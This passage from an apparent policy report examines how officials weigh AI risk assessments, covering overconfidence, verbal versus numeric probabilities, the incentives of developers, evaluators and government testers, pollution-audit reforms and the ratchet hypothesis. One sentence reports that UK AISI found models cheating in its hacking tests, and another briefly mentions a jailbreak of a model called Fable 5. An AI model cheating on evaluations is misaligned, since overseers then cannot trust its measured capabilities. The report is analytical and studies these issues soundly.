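Participants also gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. The effect was significant in two of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after seeing six new studies, a typical participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than an ideal reasoner would, and would be too certain of that estimate. Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias among Brazilian officials and found little sign of it, though their test was not very precise.

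It is hard to say how a good-news bias would affect the way officials read an AI risk assessment, because in the enrolment experiment the good news was always also the larger number. Officials could give too much weight to reassuring tests if they favour what they hope is true, or to alarming ones if they favour large effects.

### What carries over to rare catastrophes?

The finding about inertia probably applies best to AI, because inertia depends on how government offices work and not on the subject. The Brazilian result applies least, because the mayors learned about a remedy that researchers had tried and measured. An AI evaluation usually describes a danger but not what a restriction would achieve, and nobody can run a trial of a remedy for an event that has not happened.

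Officials also get very little feedback about catastrophes. A tax office can see within months whether people are paying more. But suppose one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 5%. A decade without a catastrophe has a 90% chance if the first adviser is right and a 60% chance if the second is, so it would give officials little reason to trust one over the other. It would take about 73 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and by then nobody would be using the technology that the estimates were about.

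People who rarely find out whether they were right tend to become too sure of themselves. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 national security officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

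When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Friedman scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower scores are better. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of the officials did worse than 0.25. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have some knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

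The errors were larger at the high end of the scale, so the officials were especially inclined to believe false statements. Friedman suggests this could contribute to threat inflation, in which officials treat an ambiguous danger as a certain one. But officials might be just as ready to believe that a developer's safeguards are adequate, if asked to judge that statement. An agency could guard against both mistakes by asking staff to estimate the chance that the safeguards will fail as well as the chance that they will hold.

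Some officials, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading an explanation of how overconfident earlier participants had been. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). This was a worthwhile improvement for so little time, but they still did worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

These were quick answers to a survey, and careful written analysis may be better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. He argues that first impressions still matter because they shape later analysis, and because senior officials often decide without reading much of that analysis. The June meetings about Fable 5 seem to have left little time for more than first impressions.

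### What does "a serious possibility" mean?

Many official warnings use words instead of numbers. American intelligence agencies have standard scales of terms such as "very unlikely" and "very likely", and in 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to express likelihood in percentages. One reason, given in a 2007 intelligence estimate on Iraq, is that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". The argument over this practice goes back at least to 1964, when the CIA analyst Sherman Kent wrote about it.

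The drawback is that readers supply their own numbers. Suppose evaluators warn two officials of "a serious possibility" that criminals will use a new model to disable a power grid. One reads this as 20% and the other as 80%. They agree that the attack would do $10 billion of damage, that restricting the model would halve the chance of it, and that the restriction would cost $2 billion. (All these numbers are invented.) A restriction is worth its cost if

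p > C / (r × L),

where p is the probability of the attack, C the cost of the restriction, r the share of the risk it removes and L the damage. Here the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 10), or 40%.

The official who reads the phrase as 20% expects a restriction to prevent $1 billion of damage, which is less than the restriction costs, and so would allow the release and perhaps ask the grid's operators to check their defences. The one who reads it as 80% expects the restriction to prevent $4 billion of damage and would ask the developer to hold the model back. They could argue about the value of innovation without realising that they interpret the phrase differently.

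With damage of $100 billion, the threshold falls to 4%. Both officials would then restrict the model, so the ambiguity would not affect the decision. But if the evaluators had written of "a remote possibility", an official who took that to mean 1% would allow the release, and one who took it to mean 10% would not. An evaluator writing about catastrophes therefore has most reason to use numbers instead of words when probabilities are low, which is also when numbers are hardest to justify.

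#### Do numbers make officials reckless?

A common objection to stating risks as numbers is that numbers look scientific and will make decision-makers too willing to act. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 officials at two American military colleges. The officials read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, with its chances stated either in words or in percentages ("very likely" or 80%, for example). They then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

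At one college, 199 officials read a single version of the hostage rescue, with middling odds. Average support for acting was 5.33 when the odds were given in words and 4.52 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. At the other college, 208 officials read three scenarios, with odds that varied from poor to good. Numbers lowered their support for acting by 0.1 points overall, which was not statistically significant. But for the same hostage rescue with middling odds, numbers lowered their support by 0.92 points, close to the 0.81-point drop at the first college.

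The experiment is good evidence that giving officials numbers does not make them reckless. It is weaker evidence that numbers make them cautious, because the effect was clear in only one scenario, though it appeared across all three in a larger online sample of the public. Caution in the experiment meant not launching a military operation, whereas reluctance to act on a dangerous AI model could mean leaving it on sale.

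Percentages might make the people who produce estimates more overconfident, but the evidence is mixed. In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, participants who had to give percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, especially if they were poor at the task. Friedman later found no meaningful difference between words and numbers in a larger group of officials, so the experiment is not a strong reason to avoid percentages.

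#### What a number leaves out

Officials cannot tell from a percentage alone how well founded it is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from analysts' confidence in reaching it. An estimate of 30% might come from a hundred test runs or from one expert's hunch, and an official deciding whether to pay for more testing needs to know which.

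A percentage also leaves out what a decision would change. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, argue that this is partly why decision-makers have made too little use of forecasts. Being told that an event has a 20% chance does not help an official who wants to know whether a particular policy would lower it. In the formula above, the forecast supplies p but not r. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts that state the probability under different policies. (By their own account, language models did most of the drafting, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

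The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues estimates the risk at 21% without precautions and 12% with them, which implies that precautions would remove about 43% of the risk. An official could use that figure as r in the formula, but the survey doesn't provide one for C.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest treating forecasts the way military planners treat a possible attack on Taiwan. Planners prepare for one because it is plausible and would be very damaging, without first agreeing on how likely it is. This makes sense for preparations that take few resources, such as deciding in advance whom to call after an AI agent breaks into a foreign network. It works less well when preparations take a lot of resources, because a government can't prepare for every plausible disaster and has to consider how likely each one is when choosing between them.

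### What do officials think about AI?

None of these experiments showed officials an AI evaluation. The evidence on officials and AI comes from surveys of attitudes, which can't show how a warning would change a decision. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

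| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

This is a large change for one year. The obvious explanation is that officials saw or read about what ChatGPT could do, but Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. Public concern about AI's risks grew over the same period, so some officials may have been responding to warnings and others to ChatGPT itself, and the surveys can't separate the two.

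Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, yet Democrats consistently supported more regulation. A more convincing risk assessment might therefore resolve disagreements about the facts without much changing the policy dispute. But party positions can change. Republican support for regulation rose by 25 percentage points in a year.

More than half of the officials (52%) did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% did. This could make them more dependent on whoever briefs them first, but the surveys did not test that. Most also thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions in the next few years. The results are weak evidence about how a commerce secretary or a British cabinet member would react today, because these officials do not decide whether a company may release a model and they answered three years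 before the events of 2026.

### What does the public think?

Experiments on the public can sometimes substitute for experiments on officials. Friedman found officials about as overconfident as online volunteers who took the same survey, and Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between policymakers and such volunteers. But the public does not make policy, so its views on AI matter mainly because officials answer to voters.

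*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. The voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow AI development. Over half of each group wanted international bodies or non-governmental organisations to manage the risks. Only about 26% of voters and 15% of experts would leave this to technology companies.

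This does not show that the voters were too worried. The researchers point out that experts may have reasons to play down risks they are helping to create, and that vivid subjects such as terrorism may sway voters. The expert sample is also unreliable, because the researchers wrote to 8,000 people who had published machine-learning papers and only 1.5% took part.

#### Do catastrophic warnings crowd out present harms?

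Some critics worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, both voters and experts thought existential disasters, such as the collapse of civilisation, were less likely than ethical and economic harms but would be much worse. Someone who believes this has reason to care about both kinds of harm. The researchers conclude that governments should spread their efforts across all of these risks.

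But a single survey can't show whether one worry displaces another. To find out, researchers have to show a warning about catastrophic risk to only some people, then ask everyone about present harms such as discrimination. If the people who saw the warning cared less about discrimination than the others did, that would be evidence of crowding out.

Among the local officials, 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, and 72% said the same of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, so at least 52% must have supported both. This counts against the idea that officials see privacy and safety as conflicting aims, although "safe, robust and fair" covers much more than catastrophic risk.

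An official can support one policy in a survey without giving up another, but a legislature has limited time for hearings and votes. Warnings about catastrophic risk could therefore take up time that would have gone to present harms, even if every member cared about both. Neither survey measured whether this happens. A researcher could look for it by comparing what committees and agencies worked on before and after a prominent warning.

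## What do assessors gain or lose by raising an alarm?

An official who receives an AI risk assessment can seldom repeat the tests, so they have to decide how much to trust the people who ran them. All of those people, whether developers selling a product or government testers trying to satisfy a minister, can gain from both alarming and reassuring results.

### Does fear help a developer?

A developer that calls its model dangerous also tells customers that the model is powerful. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, the announcement also advertised the model to companies that need hacking skills for their own defense. Warnings may also attract recruits and give a developer more say over the rules that follow. But a developer that rates its model as dangerous has to pay for safeguards, refuse more of its customers' requests and perhaps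 delay a release while competitors keep selling theirs.

Developers therefore face opposite accusations, of exaggerating risks and of understating them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of exaggeration in October 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

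Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks meant a particular form, in which a big company asks for rules because they hurt its smaller rivals more. This can happen. A rule that costs every developer $2 million a year would take 0.03% of revenue from a company earning $7 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's size at the time, but 2% from one earning $100 million.

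Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Anthropic's chief executive gave the fullest reply a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He said he would have preferred a single national standard but could not wait for Congress. He added that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's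 most important customers.

The exemption is a strong answer because it removes most of the burden from the companies that Sacks said Anthropic wanted to hurt. A smaller developer still has some duties under SB 53 if it trains a model above the computing threshold, but few startups can afford to. The argument about customers is weaker, because capture would be aimed at startups that compete with Anthropic by training their own models, not at the customers that build products on Claude.

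Sacks was still making the accusation in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes a podcast on which the investor Gavin Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". That claim is hearsay, and the more serious worry is that Amodei had by then argued that the government should have the power to block models. Such a power might favour established companies more than a disclosure law does, because they can more easily afford months of official testing.

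If Anthropic's warnings were a business strategy, they had mixed results. In June 2026 worried officials forced the company to take its two best models off the market, and Sacks defended the officials' decision.

Motives also don't determine whether a warning is true. Sacks invests in technology companies, which may gain from lighter regulation, but he could still be right about Anthropic. Anthropic has an interest in looking powerful, but UK AISI, which sells no models, tested Mythos Preview and confirmed that it could hack.

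#### Do developers hide danger?

The opposite accusation is that developers who assess their own models play down what they find. This is harder to document because successful concealment leaves little evidence. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said that letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks. Even the Trump administration has expressed some distrust. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of its Super Intelligence Force, said officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

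As a small example, Anthropic's first statement about the Fable 5 jailbreak left out the code that the model had written to exploit a flaw. The omission may have been innocent, since much weaker models could write the same code, but it was also convenient for Anthropic.

Both accusations can be true of the same company. A general warning about the future of AI does a developer little harm and may earn it influence, whereas an admission about a product already on sale can drive customers away. We should therefore expect developers to speak more openly about the dangers of AI in general than about those of their current models. Readers can give more weight to warnings that go against the developer's own interests. For example, OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra delayed the model and limited who could use its hacking functions, which makes it better evidence of danger than an essay by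 a chief executive.

### Evaluators, testers and forecasters

Independent evaluators need the developer's permission to do their work. Developers can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as ABC News notes, so a group that embarrasses a company may not be invited back. Outsiders would rarely notice, because a developer doesn't have to explain why it chose one evaluator over another.

Non-profit evaluators that live on donations may instead feel pressure to raise alarms, because people who donate out of fear of an AI catastrophe might lose interest in a group that keeps finding little to worry about. There is some evidence that this pressure is not overwhelming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a biology laboratory. The trial's funders included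 Sentinel Bio, which supports work against biological catastrophes, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The researchers published the main result even though it was reassuring.

Commercial testers benefit from general worry about AI, because worried governments and companies buy more tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite projections that the world market for checking AI systems could reach $276 billion a year by 2030. But a tester that developers pay also has a reason to be lenient with each developer.

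Scale AI, an American company, has reasons both to raise alarms and to avoid raising them. In October 2026 it published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, to measure how much models help with work that could be either useful or harmful. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy said the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Scale would therefore gain if officials found more dangers worth measuring, although the government chose chemistry as the subject. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Scale also has a reason to be lenient with at least one developer.

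Forecasters mainly risk their reputations, but they risk little by forecasting rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 21% chance by 2030 and another gives it 1%. If nothing happens, the squared error is 0.044 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Both errors are small, and the first forecaster can fairly say that they never predicted it would happen. In the meantime, their gains and losses depend more on their audience, since journalists may prefer the larger number and colleagues may think less of anyone far from the consensus. Anonymous surveys such as the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues reduce this pressure, but they also prevent anyone from holding an individual accountable for a bad forecast.

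### The American testing centre

Government testers depend on ministers for money, staff and often permission to publish. CAISSI has had trouble with all three.

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). He also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The two tasks conflict, because evidence that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign government justify regulating it. Wired had earlier reported that staff had instructions to prioritise reducing "ideological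 bias" in models, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

In April 2026 the centre's new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also been acting director since. ABC News puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

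The centre's small budget makes it more dependent on the companies it tests. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic offered government testers computing power and staff to work alongside them, which the centre would find hard to refuse. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so it doesn't seem to want to avoid scrutiny, though it may also prefer a single federal tester to a different one in each state.

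In an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November, two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently become involved in running the centre and that a White House office had started receiving informal reports from the centre's staff. A month earlier, The Information had reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays that report, the three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before, around the time of the director's dismissal, but neither report connects the two events.

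Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, so staff who report to his office may hesitate to bring him another warning. Assessors could also face pressure to find a risk. The offices that Kratsios and Cairncross lead asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and officials who have restricted a model may want a test result that justifies the decision, especially if they distrust the company.

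The argument for closeness is that testers with direct access to the White House might get more attention and possibly more money. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The events of June 2026 support the argument about attention. Amazon got a response to the Fable 5 jailbreak within a day of its chief executive speaking to the treasury secretary, despite its conflicting roles as investor and competitor. If the American testers had been as well connected, officials might have asked them how serious Amazon's finding was before acting on it.

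However, access to leaders doesn't require secrecy. UK AISI is part of the British government and wrote directly to the Prime Minister in November, but it still publishes many of its results. The loss of CAISSI's public reports is therefore more worrying than the new reporting line. No source has described a case in which the White House changed a finding. But outsiders could compare the figures in the DeepSeek evaluation that the centre published in 2025 with Lutnick's boasts about American dominance, which they can't do with unpublished reports.

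### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients?

The strongest evidence on assessors' incentives comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got work and how they were paid.

Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. This suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent engineers who later measured the same plants found that 59% did. Across all pollutants,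 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system for two years. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

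Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the difference must have come from their incentives rather than their honesty or skill.

A simple way to see why is that a false report pays when

B > p × L,

where B is what the auditor gains by pleasing the client, p is the chance of getting caught and L is what the auditor then loses. Random assignment reduced B, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Repeat visits raised p, and better pay raised L. If p is 20%, lying stops paying once the loss is more than five times the gain. An auditor who lies often is also very likely to get caught eventually, because ten false readings would have an 89% chance of including at least one that the engineers repeat.

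The plants also responded, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was just above the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain, since it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations after capping the most extreme readings.

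Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. But the pollution auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The experiment convinced the regulator to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks for its audits. 3ie (2019), which funds such evaluations, reports that the regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment with the reform.

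#### Which parts could AI testing copy?

| Part of the reform | What an AI version might look like | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body assigns an evaluator from an approved list | Few groups have the skills |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Developers pay a levy, and the public body pays evaluators | Someone must set the levy and control the pool |
| Unannounced repeat checks | Another team reruns some tests and reads the logs | Developers would have to give a second team access |
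| Bonus for accuracy | Evaluators earn more when repeat tests agree with theirs | Results vary by chance |

A central pool looks easiest to copy because it needs only money and an administrator. Full random assignment would be hard because there are so few qualified evaluators and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields such as financial auditing. A developer could similarly keep an assigned evaluator for two or three years before having to switch.

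Repeat checks are in some ways easier for AI than for pollution, because a model stays the same between tests while a chimney's emissions change. But a second team would need to run many attempts. If one team saw a model succeed in 3 of 10 attacks and another saw 6 of 10, the difference would reveal very little about either team's honesty, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time. Reading the logs may be more useful. UK AISI has found models cheating in its hacking tests, and an evaluator who wanted an alarming result, or just a quick one, could easily count the cheated attempts as successes.

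The White House Accord of September 2026 is closer to Gujarat's old system, because no public body assigns or pays the auditors, and they report to the company's board. Kupor has suggested that officials should keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. That would be an improvement, but auditors would still not be randomly assigned or centrally paid.

Nobody has shown that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, so there may be less dishonesty to remove. Honest audits might also change AI developers' behavior less. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because accurate reports exposed them to heavy penalties, whereas the American measures described earlier do not require officials to act when a model gets a bad result.

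### Have the alarms been accurate?

Biology is the best test case because researchers have run experiments on the danger that led Anthropic to add precautionary protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI to do the same for ChatGPT agent that July.

The trial by Hong and colleagues ran from June to August that year. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Half had ordinary internet access, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Opus 4, without the safety filters. The published list of models does not include ChatGPT agent.

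Of the participants with AI, 5.2% (4 of 77) completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% (5 of 76) of those without, a difference too small to be meaningful. Participants with AI did get further in most of the procedures, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

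Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. They expected about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were 4, so they clearly underestimated how hard the work was. Their prediction that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25 could still be right, because the trial is compatible with AI multiplying that rate by anything from 0.25 to 2.6. When Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

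Anthropic and OpenAI had claimed only that they couldn't rule out their models giving serious help with making viruses, and the trial couldn't quite rule it out either. The trial would be strong evidence against a claim that the models could turn beginners into people able to make viruses, but neither company had claimed that. Neither has said how large an increase would count as meaningful. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, since a more skilled user might get more out of the same models, and models have improved a lot since the trial.

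Forecasts of AI progress have erred in the other direction, by underestimating it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and forecasters with strong records how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6% and the forecasters put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss could be chance, but both groups also gave low odds to the scores that models later reached on several other tests.

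Experts underestimated how quickly models would learn to pass tests, and overestimated how many beginners would succeed in a real laboratory with AI's help. An assessor could make both mistakes at once, being too relaxed about capability and too worried about its consequences, because a risk assessment requires judging both. The consequences may be especially hard to judge in biology, because a model can't do the physical laboratory work.

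Warnings about hacking have a better record, perhaps because AI agents can carry out an entire hack on a computer. The Hugging Face break-in resembled what OpenAI had warned about in April 2025, but the damage was far below what assessors call a catastrophe.

#### If a warning works, nothing happens

People often judge old warnings by whether the disaster arrived. This is unfair to any warning that people acted on, because the precautions may be the reason it didn't. If p₀ is the chance of harm without precautions and e is the share of the risk they remove, the chance of harm that remains is

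p₀ × (1 − e).

A year without harm can't show whether a warning was wise or the precautions were a waste of money. Suppose the risk for the year is 20% and precautions remove nine-tenths of it. The remaining risk is 2%, the same as if the risk had been 2% from the start and the precautions had done nothing. A harmless year is 98% likely in both cases.

The Delphi survey has the same problem. Its estimated chance of a catastrophe is 21% without extra precautions and 12% with them, so the chance of avoiding one is 79% or 88%. Because these are so close, reaching 2030 without a catastrophe will barely help anyone decide whether the precautions mattered.

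When no disaster follows a warning, it can be hard to tell whether the warning prevented one or was wrong. People may therefore call an assessor a scaremonger even though the warning worked, while an assessor who was wrong may claim credit for preventing a disaster.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by testing claims about capability separately from claims about harm. Hong and colleagues did this when they gave beginners models without safety filters, so the filters couldn't explain why so few succeeded. Developers could also publish how often people try to misuse a model and how many of those attempts their safeguards block. A large number of serious blocked attempts would suggest that the danger was real, although developers would have to show how they distinguished attackers from curious students.

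Another way to check warnings about a closed model is to look at what happens without the precautions. Downloadable Chinese models catch up with closed ones at hacking within months, often with much weaker safeguards. If the warnings were right, one might expect attackers to do more damage once they can download an equally capable model. This comparison is also imperfect, because defenders who took the warnings seriously will have spent those months fixing their systems.

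## Do alarming findings ratchet up the response?

If responses to alarming AI findings work like a ratchet, every false alarm leaves behind restrictions or crash programmes that nobody removes, so even an honest assessor should hesitate before raising an alarm. A mistaken warning does much less harm if responses fall back once someone has answered it.

The idea comes from Robert Higgs, an American economist and historian. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) he argued that the US government grew in jumps during the two world wars and the Great Depression. It shrank after each crisis, but usually not to the size it would have reached without the crisis. Higgs explains in *Government Growth* that emergency powers survive in laws, court rulings and official decisions. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War. Many Americans who opposed big government in 1930 also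 came to support it after living with it for fifteen years.

Higgs also argued that the jump happens because people in an emergency want the government to act at once and have little patience for debate, which lets officials follow their own preferences more than usual. Officials tend to choose measures that hide the cost, such as drafting soldiers instead of paying enough to attract volunteers. The order against Claude Fable 5 fits this description fairly well, because officials issued it within about a day and the cost fell on Anthropic and its customers instead of the federal budget.

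### What would count as a ratchet?

For AI, the hypothesis makes three claims, and each of them could turn out to be false:

- the response rises when a finding alarms people;
- it does not fall back once someone answers the alarm, either by showing that the danger was smaller than people feared or by fixing it;
- the next response starts from a higher base.

One can measure how much of a response survives as

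share retained = (r − b) / (p − b),

where p is the response at its peak, r is the response after someone has answered the alarm, and b is what it would have been by then without any alarm. A share of 1 is a complete ratchet and 0 is a full reversal. Higgs claims only that the share stays above zero.

It is hard to estimate b, the level the response would have reached without the alarming finding. Suppose an agency tests 10 models a year, raises this to 50 after a scare and later settles at 20. It seems to have kept a quarter of the increase. But if developers are now releasing twice as many models, the agency might have reached 20 tests a year anyway, in which case none of the increase due to the scare has lasted.

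#### Objections to Higgs

Economists have argued about b for decades. Tyler Cowen objected that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the developed world. This objection led Bryan Caplan to give up Higgs's theory, but he partly returned to it on Econlib (2014) after looking at the data. Sweden had armed itself heavily to stay neutral, and the Second World War raised its government spending by 25 percentage points of national income, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen replied that Swedish spending later returned to its long-run trend, contrary to Higgs's theory. Caplan thought the trend itself had become steeper in the 1930s.

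The figures in Higgs's own encyclopedia entry support Cowen's view. Swedish government spending rose from 16.5% of GDP in 1937 to 31% in 1960 and 60.1% in 1980. The share therefore rose about twice as much in two decades of peace as in the earlier period that included the war.

Statistical tests give the ratchet theory limited support. Holcombe's *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* (1993) could clearly identify ratchets in American data since 1800 only for the First World War and the Depression. Durevall and Henrekson's *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (2010) found some sign of a ratchet in Britain but concluded that ratchets were not a general cause of spending growth in either Britain or Sweden. According to Econlib's *Government Spending*, a ratchet can't account for the steady growth in American government spending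 since 1953.

Higgs replied in *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (History News Network, 2008) that his critics had mistaken a theory about power for one about spending. The Second World War gave a generation of officials contacts, attitudes and a taste for power that they took into the Cold War, and budget data would not show these changes.

This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because some attitude or contact survives almost any crisis. To test the theory properly, it helps to ask separately whether officials or developers ended the measure itself (the ban, the pause or the missile programme) and whether a formal power or procedure outlived it.

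### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Two months later American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In February 1960 the agencies lowered the forecast for mid-1961 to between 140 and 200. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four.

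The estimators could not see most of the Soviet Union, and they reasoned that a lack of evidence for missiles did not mean there were none. OpenAI and Anthropic reason in much the same way when they restrict one of their own models because they can't rule out that it is dangerous. But when the danger is a rival's missiles, the same reasoning is an argument for building more of one's own.

Some of the agencies also stood to gain from particular estimates. In 1960 the Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the Air Force 200, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that high numbers benefited the Air Force as an institution, and that Democratic candidates benefited from quoting them. When the other agencies lowered their estimates to 10 to 25,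 the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and kept his estimate at about 50, according to a note to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

#### What America built

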